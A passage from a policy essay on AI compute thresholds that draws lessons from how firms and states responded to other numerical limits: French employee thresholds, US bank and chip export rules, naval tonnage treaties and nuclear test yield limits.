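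One policy works even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. The company spends the first year entirely on safety. Its total compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in Gan's main scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a version with seven and a half months of safety work at the start reduces that loss to 4.1%.

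These figures suggest that a well-planned delay would be well worth its cost, but they are illustrations based on one group's guesses. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If it does so much more slowly than Gan assumes, the necessary delay would be longer than the American lead, and the United States would fall behind unless China stopped too.

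## How firms and states behaved under other numerical limits

No government has yet enforced a ceiling on training compute, so most predictions about how developers would respond are guesses. The closest thing to evidence is how firms and states responded to the numerical limits governments have set on many other things, including the size of companies, the speed of chips and the weight of warships.

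### Bunching at 49 employees

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. In the years around 2000, they had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and send the government monthly details of employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once also cost more for companies of that size. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how companies reacted.

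Many of them stopped growing at 49. Economists call this bunching, and to detect it they have to work out how many firms there would be at each size without the rule. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, which means that a graph of the number of firms against their size is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. At the slope Garicano and colleagues estimated for French manufacturing, firms with 49 employees should be only about 4% more common than firms with 50:

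(50 ÷ 49)^1.8 ≈ 1.04.

The actual drop was much sharper. There were more firms than expected with about 46 to 49 employees, and fewer than expected from 50 to around 59. About 12% of firms with exactly 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. Firms in the 46 to 49 range were unusually productive for their size, which suggests that some would otherwise have grown.

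Most of the estimated cost comes from larger firms, which accept the duties but hire fewer people as a result. This is why the line above the valley is straight again but lower. Garicano and colleagues calculated that the rules had the same effect as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The bulge was observed in the data, but the GDP figures come from a model of the French economy and depend heavily on what it assumes about wages.

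Some of the bulge below 50 employees may come from misreporting. The drop at 50 is less clear in payroll records than in tax returns, and a group of French economists including Philippe Askenazy and Thomas Breda argued in 2022 that many firms were under-reporting their staff. If they are right, part of the response was evasion, which researchers cannot distinguish from avoidance using tax returns alone. France has softened the rules, and many of the duties now begin only after a firm has been above the threshold for five years in a row.

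The French rule is more like a compute trigger, such as the EU's, than a ceiling, because a firm may grow past 50 employees if it accepts the duties. But those duties apply to every employee for as long as the firm stays large, while the EU's add perhaps 1% to the cost of a very expensive model, so a developer has much less reason to stay just below the threshold. Under a ceiling, heavy bunching would suggest the law was working, because every developer that wanted a larger model and obeyed the law would end up just below the limit.

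### Banks with $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set thresholds for American banks at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. A bank above $10 billion comes under the federal consumer finance regulator and faces a cap on the fees it charges shops for debit card payments. The cap cut the average fee for large banks from about 44 cents to 24 cents, so a bank that grows from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion can lose a large part of its card income. The fee rule is based on a bank's assets on 31 December, which gives a bank near the threshold a reason to sell some just before that date.

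Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao applied the bunching method to these thresholds in their 2023 paper *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, and found that banks clustered below them. This clustering implied costs that were substantial but significantly lower than those banks reported when asked. AI companies' estimates of what a threshold would cost them may deserve similar scepticism.

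In 2018 Congress raised the main asset threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, and left regulators some discretion over banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the looser rules after 2018 had made supervision less effective. Poor management and rising interest rates also contributed to the failure, so the old threshold might not have saved the bank.

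Regulators have far better information about banks than about AI models, because banks file audited accounts every quarter and examiners visit them. Banks also have more reason to grow past a threshold, as Dean Ball pointed out.

### Heavier cars

Some limits depend on another feature of the product. Japan's fuel-economy targets used to fall in steps as a car's weight increased, so a manufacturer could sometimes qualify for an easier target by adding a few kilograms. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found in 2018 that Japanese cars bunched at weights just above these steps. They estimated that manufacturers had made about 10% of models heavier in response, by an average of 110 kilograms. This partly worked against the rule's purpose, because heavier cars burn more fuel, and it also made the cars more dangerous to other people in a crash.

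The United States bases its fuel-economy targets on a vehicle's footprint, the area between its four wheels. The targets ease gradually as footprint increases, rather than in steps, but they still reward size. In a 2012 simulation, Kate Whitefoot and Steven Skerlos found that the footprint rule gave manufacturers a reason to increase average vehicle size by between 2% and 32%. American vehicles have grown since then, but mostly because buyers have switched from saloons to SUVs and pickups, so the rule's contribution is hard to determine. Light trucks also have easier targets than cars, and Chrysler designed its PT Cruiser, a small hatchback, to qualify as a truck.

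Compute rules can create the same incentive. The European Commission's one-third rule lets someone modify another company's model without taking on a developer's duties if the modification uses no more than a third of the compute used to train the original. That limit is 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but only 10^24 for one trained with 3 × 10^24. A company planning a large modification therefore has a reason to start with the model trained with more compute, which is likely to be more capable.

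The comparison with cars is also weak because fuel standards apply to the average of everything a manufacturer sells. A few inefficient vehicles do little harm if the rest are efficient, but a limit on the average AI model would not stop a developer from releasing a single catastrophically dangerous one.

### Chips for China

US limits on AI chip exports to China are the closest case to a compute ceiling. The first rule, which took effect in October 2022, covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a data exchange speed of 600 gigabytes a second.

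The US export limits covered only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing speed and link speed, so Nvidia could comply by getting below one of them. It had about $400 million of Chinese sales at risk in one quarter. A month after the limits were announced, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a new chip in China, the A800, with the link speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second and the processing speed unchanged. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) described this as the first reported American attempt to make an advanced processor that followed the rules. In 2023 Nvidia also cut the link speed of the much faster H100 and called the result the H800.

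Slower links between chips make it less efficient to train a model on thousands of them, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times MIRI's proposed ceiling.

American officials acknowledged the weakness within a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, reported in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside the 2022 rule could offer "nearly comparable" training capability. It dropped the test of link speed and added one for performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials worried that Chinese companies would buy larger numbers of weaker chips, but a low limit on the score alone would also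 have covered gaming chips and obsolete ones. They added the density test because it separates modern chips from old ones.

Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a full licence if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Suppose a company designs a chip that scores 4,700. To stay below the density limit, it has to spread the circuits over at least

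4,700 ÷ 5.92 ≈ 794 square millimetres,

which is close to the largest chip that factories can make. Putting several small chips on one circuit board doesn't help, because the rule adds them together. There is also a band below the main limits in which exporters must notify the government and wait up to 25 days for an answer.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall below that band too. The table shows how close some of these chips came to their limits.

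| Chip | Limits it had to stay below | The chip's figures |
|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Link speed of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H800 (2023) | Link speed of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 (2024) | Score of 2,400 and density of 3.2 | 2,368 and 2.9 |
| H200 (licensed in 2026) | Score of 21,000 and memory speed of 6,500 GB/s | About 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X (eligible in 2026) | Score of 21,000 and memory speed of 6,500 GB/s | About 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s |

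The H20 scored 1.3% below the new limit. That limit still achieved much more than the old one, because the H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing speed. But Nvidia gave it very fast memory, which no rule restricted and which matters a great deal for running finished models. Chinese companies ordered more H20s for DeepSeek's models in early 2025, and Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in one quarter.

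In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer needed. By late July the Trump administration had signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China.

The limits then rose a long way. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory is slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule lists the H200 and MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores less than 1% below the limit. AMD had already been selling it for over a year, so this time officials had fitted the limit to the chip. A chip or model just below a legal limit is therefore not proof that its maker was avoiding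 the rule.

The 2026 policy also added checks. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States. The sales cap addresses the main gap in any limit on individual chips, which is that a buyer can get more of them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November. At 40% use, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about seven weeks.

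China had not yet approved those chips for import. It had restricted imports to encourage its own chip industry, though several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

The newest American rule deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips to any data centre that they know will give companies based in China access to chips with a total score above 12,000,000, equal to about 760 H200s. The rule counts linked data centres that operate as one together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients published the same day, already suggests that companies with several sites assess whether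 to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

The same rule formally ended most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting the parameters of some advanced models. Those controls, which had their own threshold of 10^26 operations, never had much practical effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule.

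Two lessons carry over to AI models fairly directly. The first is that if a law covers only models or machines that meet two conditions, developers will avoid whichever condition is cheaper to avoid. Executive Order 14110 had this flaw. As Ansari describes it, the reporting duty applied only to computing clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations a second and 100 gigabits a second of networking, so a developer could have escaped it by using slower cables. The second is that engineers improve whatever the law doesn't measure. Nvidia kept processing speed in 2022 and increased memory speed in 2024, and a developer facing a training limit would put its effort into inference.

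A chip is easier to regulate than a training run. Its maker publishes its specifications, a laboratory can confirm them, and they don't change after sale. Nvidia also had to satisfy only its own government, which could change the limits at any time. Two rival governments that each held a veto over a treaty could not have replaced a failed limit within a year.

### Warships of 10,000 tons

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five rival naval powers agreed to limit their total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

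The limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a large effect. The American plan that opened the conference called for scrapping 66 ships, some still being built, and the final treaty came close to it. Apart from two British ships that the treaty specifically allowed, no signatory started a new battleship for about ten years.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships, but warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches didn't count towards any total. All five navies began building cruisers at or near those limits, and they eventually had about 50 of them. Few admirals had wanted such large cruisers before. The upper limit became the standard design, and competition moved from battleships to cruisers.

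Japan also planned a small aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, because carriers under 10,000 tons didn't count either. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed both gaps. It limited the total tonnage of cruisers and separated heavy from light ones by the size of their guns. Japan responded with the Mogami class, light cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and replaced those guns with 8-inch ones once the treaties had lapsed.

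There were no inspections, and some governments cheated. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were more than 10% over the limit. British officials confirmed this only by luck, when one of the cruisers, the *Gorizia*, entered the Gibraltar dockyard for repairs in 1936. By then the system was already ending. Japan had given notice in 1934 that it would leave, and in 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum weight.

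Naval planners also used the treaty to move into a newer technology. The United States and Japan turned unfinished battlecruisers into large aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed, and carriers mattered more than battleships in the Second World War. A limit on training could similarly push money and talent into another route to powerful AI, though nobody can know in advance whether that route would be more or less dangerous.

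Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés could watch, while a trained AI model can be copied onto a portable drive. This makes the naval treaty an optimistic comparison for AI. However, the treaty depended on five navies with very different ambitions, and the departure of one was enough to end it. A compute treaty might avoid that disadvantage.

### Explosions of 150 kilotons

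The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which MIRI cites as a precedent, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit.

At first each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions using distant earthquake sensors. The estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 75 or 300. The negotiators had expected some trouble like this and agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year wouldn't count as violations. In the 1980s the Reagan administration nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Much of the apparent excess arose because the rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so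 a formula based on Nevada overstated Soviet yields. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

That same year, the two countries settled the argument by letting each other's scientists measure a test on site. In 1990, 16 years after agreeing on the limit, they agreed on how to check it, signing a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons.

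Both sides kept to the limit, but it restrained weapons much less than tests. Designers learned to test a large bomb at reduced power and calculate how it would perform at full power. The American B83 bomb, which entered service in 1983, has a maximum yield of about 1.2 megatons, eight times the largest test the treaty allowed. This raises a concern about a compute ceiling, because AI developers could also run small experiments and extrapolate from them. The ceiling would still stop them from lawfully building the full-size model, whereas the test ban never limited the size of a finished bomb.

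Estimates of compute can be as uncertain as seismologists' estimates of an explosion's yield. But sensors on other continents can record an explosion, whereas measuring the heat and electricity use of a training run doesn't show how many operations went into one model.

### Whether AI models bunch

No study has yet shown that AI models bunch below the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* counted about 30 public models above the lower threshold and two above the higher one in April 2025, but counting models above a threshold doesn't show whether others bunch below it. The EU's duties began only in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, so developers had planned many of today's models before either law applied.

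Public data probably couldn't show bunching even if it existed. Garicano and colleagues found that the French bulge almost vanishes from a graph if the error in measuring firm size has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI intends its most reliable compute figures to be right within a factor of 3, with 90% probability. On the same scale, that is a standard deviation of

ln 3 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.67.

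The French study also covered about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Suppose that developers release 20 models a year with compute near 10^25 FLOP, and that without a law ten would fall on each side of the line. If three developers shrank their models to avoid the EU's duties, there would be 13 below and seven above. Even if compute were measured perfectly, a split at least that uneven in the same direction would happen by chance about 13% of the time.

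Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is weak evidence of avoidance, because he added that many took far less. A company trying to escape a threshold at the lowest cost would stop just below it, as French firms do by staying at 49 employees. Anthropic also has obvious commercial reasons to make its models cheaper to train.

Regulators could collect figures from developers whose models fall somewhat below the line, much as American officials ask for notice of chips just below the export limits. In Europe, a band starting at 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover the relevant models. The French experience suggests that officials should also check some of the figures independently, since developers could report a model above the line as below it and stay within the Commission's 30% tolerance.

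### A simulation of precise rules

A FLOP limit is about as precise as a legal rule can be, which supporters consider one of its main advantages. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) examines whether precision also makes a rule easier to exploit. Its evidence comes entirely from simulated firms, so it can show only what follows from the simulation's assumptions.

Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 periods. Each firm chooses among seven strategies, which range from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Firms learn from their own profits and copy successful competitors. The regulator audits firms, and customers avoid those that seem risky. The study simulates each type of regulation 30 times and measures how many firms end up just inside the legal limit.

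| Type of rule | Share of firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Precise and fixed | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Precise, with regular updates | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| Precise, with anti-gaming measures | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Precise rules led to more crowding near the limit and more harm than vague ones. Updating the rule in response to problems reduced harm slightly but barely changed the crowding, because firms moved to the new limit. The anti-gaming version did better without increasing the expected number of audits. It made audits near the limit less predictable and let the regulator intervene when a firm seemed to be causing harm, even if it was within the limit. Most of the reduction in harm came from the second measure. Removing it raised harm to 0.197, whereas removing the randomness from audits raised harm only to 0.179.

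In He's model, precise rules leave more firms near the limit than vague rules do, mostly because the model also assumes that precise rules let firms adjust faster, make them copy each other more and increase the harm from loopholes. When only the regulator's measurements were more precise, the share of firms near the limit was 0.376, barely above the figure for vague rules. The other assumptions might be wrong for AI. Developers keep their training methods secret, so they may find it harder to copy a competitor's loophole.

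He concludes only that precise rules need a backstop, not that they are bad. The EU's AI Act provides one by letting the Commission designate a dangerous model that falls below 10^25 FLOP. California's law has no equivalent. A treaty with only a compute ceiling would be the precise, fixed rule in the table, while Miotti's draft adds a separate ban on superintelligence regardless of compute.

### What made limits hold

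The limits that banned something outright are the most relevant to a ceiling. They differed in what they measured, how often governments changed them, who checked compliance and how many parties they covered.

| Limit | Closeness to the real concern | Revision | Checks | Parties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip link speed (2022) | Loose | Replaced after a year | Published specifications | Mainly Nvidia | Near-equivalent chips within a month |
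| Chip score and density (2023) | Closer | Tightened in 2025, loosened in 2026 | Laboratory tests from 2026 | Mainly Nvidia | Much slower chips, but no limit on numbers |
| Battleship tonnage (1922) | Fairly close | Extended in 1930 | None | Five navies | Held until Japan left |
| Cruiser size (1922) | Loose | Total tonnage added in 1930 | None | Five navies | A new race, and some cheating |
| Nuclear test yield (1974) | Very close | Never | Seismology, then site visits | Two states | Held |

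Whether a limit lasted seems to have depended most on how closely its measure matched the concern behind it. A kiloton meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974, so the test ban needed no revision. Nvidia could reduce link speed with little harm to its customers, so the 2022 chip limit failed almost at once. Training compute is somewhere between the two. Developers can't cut it without losing some capability, but they get more capability from a given amount every year, so a compute ceiling would need revising about as often as the chip rules. The EU's threshold has no formula for these revisions, so the Commission has to decide on each one.

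Frequent revision is also risky, because the people who revise a limit can loosen it. The American chip limit rose more than fourfold in January 2026 after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, and Congress raised the threshold for banks five years before Silicon Valley Bank failed. A treaty that requires both the United States and China to agree to any change would protect its limits from this kind of pressure, but tightening them would also be slow.

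Some limits held without inspection because violations were hard to hide. The limits on battleships, which are very hard to hide, lasted for over a decade this way. Where governments could cheat unobserved, as with the weight of a cruiser, some did. Large data centres would be harder to hide than the small clusters that could break a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would directly restrict a few companies in two or three countries, while one of 10^24 would restrict thousands of organisations. French manufacturers are a better guide than the superpowers to how that many organisations would behave.

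The test ban and the battleship limits also restricted things that the parties were fairly willing to give up. Neither superpower had much need for larger tests by the mid-1970s, and all five governments wanted to spend less on battleships after the First World War. Japan left the naval system when it decided that it needed a bigger navy than the treaties allowed. No AI company or major government would currently be glad to stop paying for larger models, though the cost of the next generation of data centres could change some minds.
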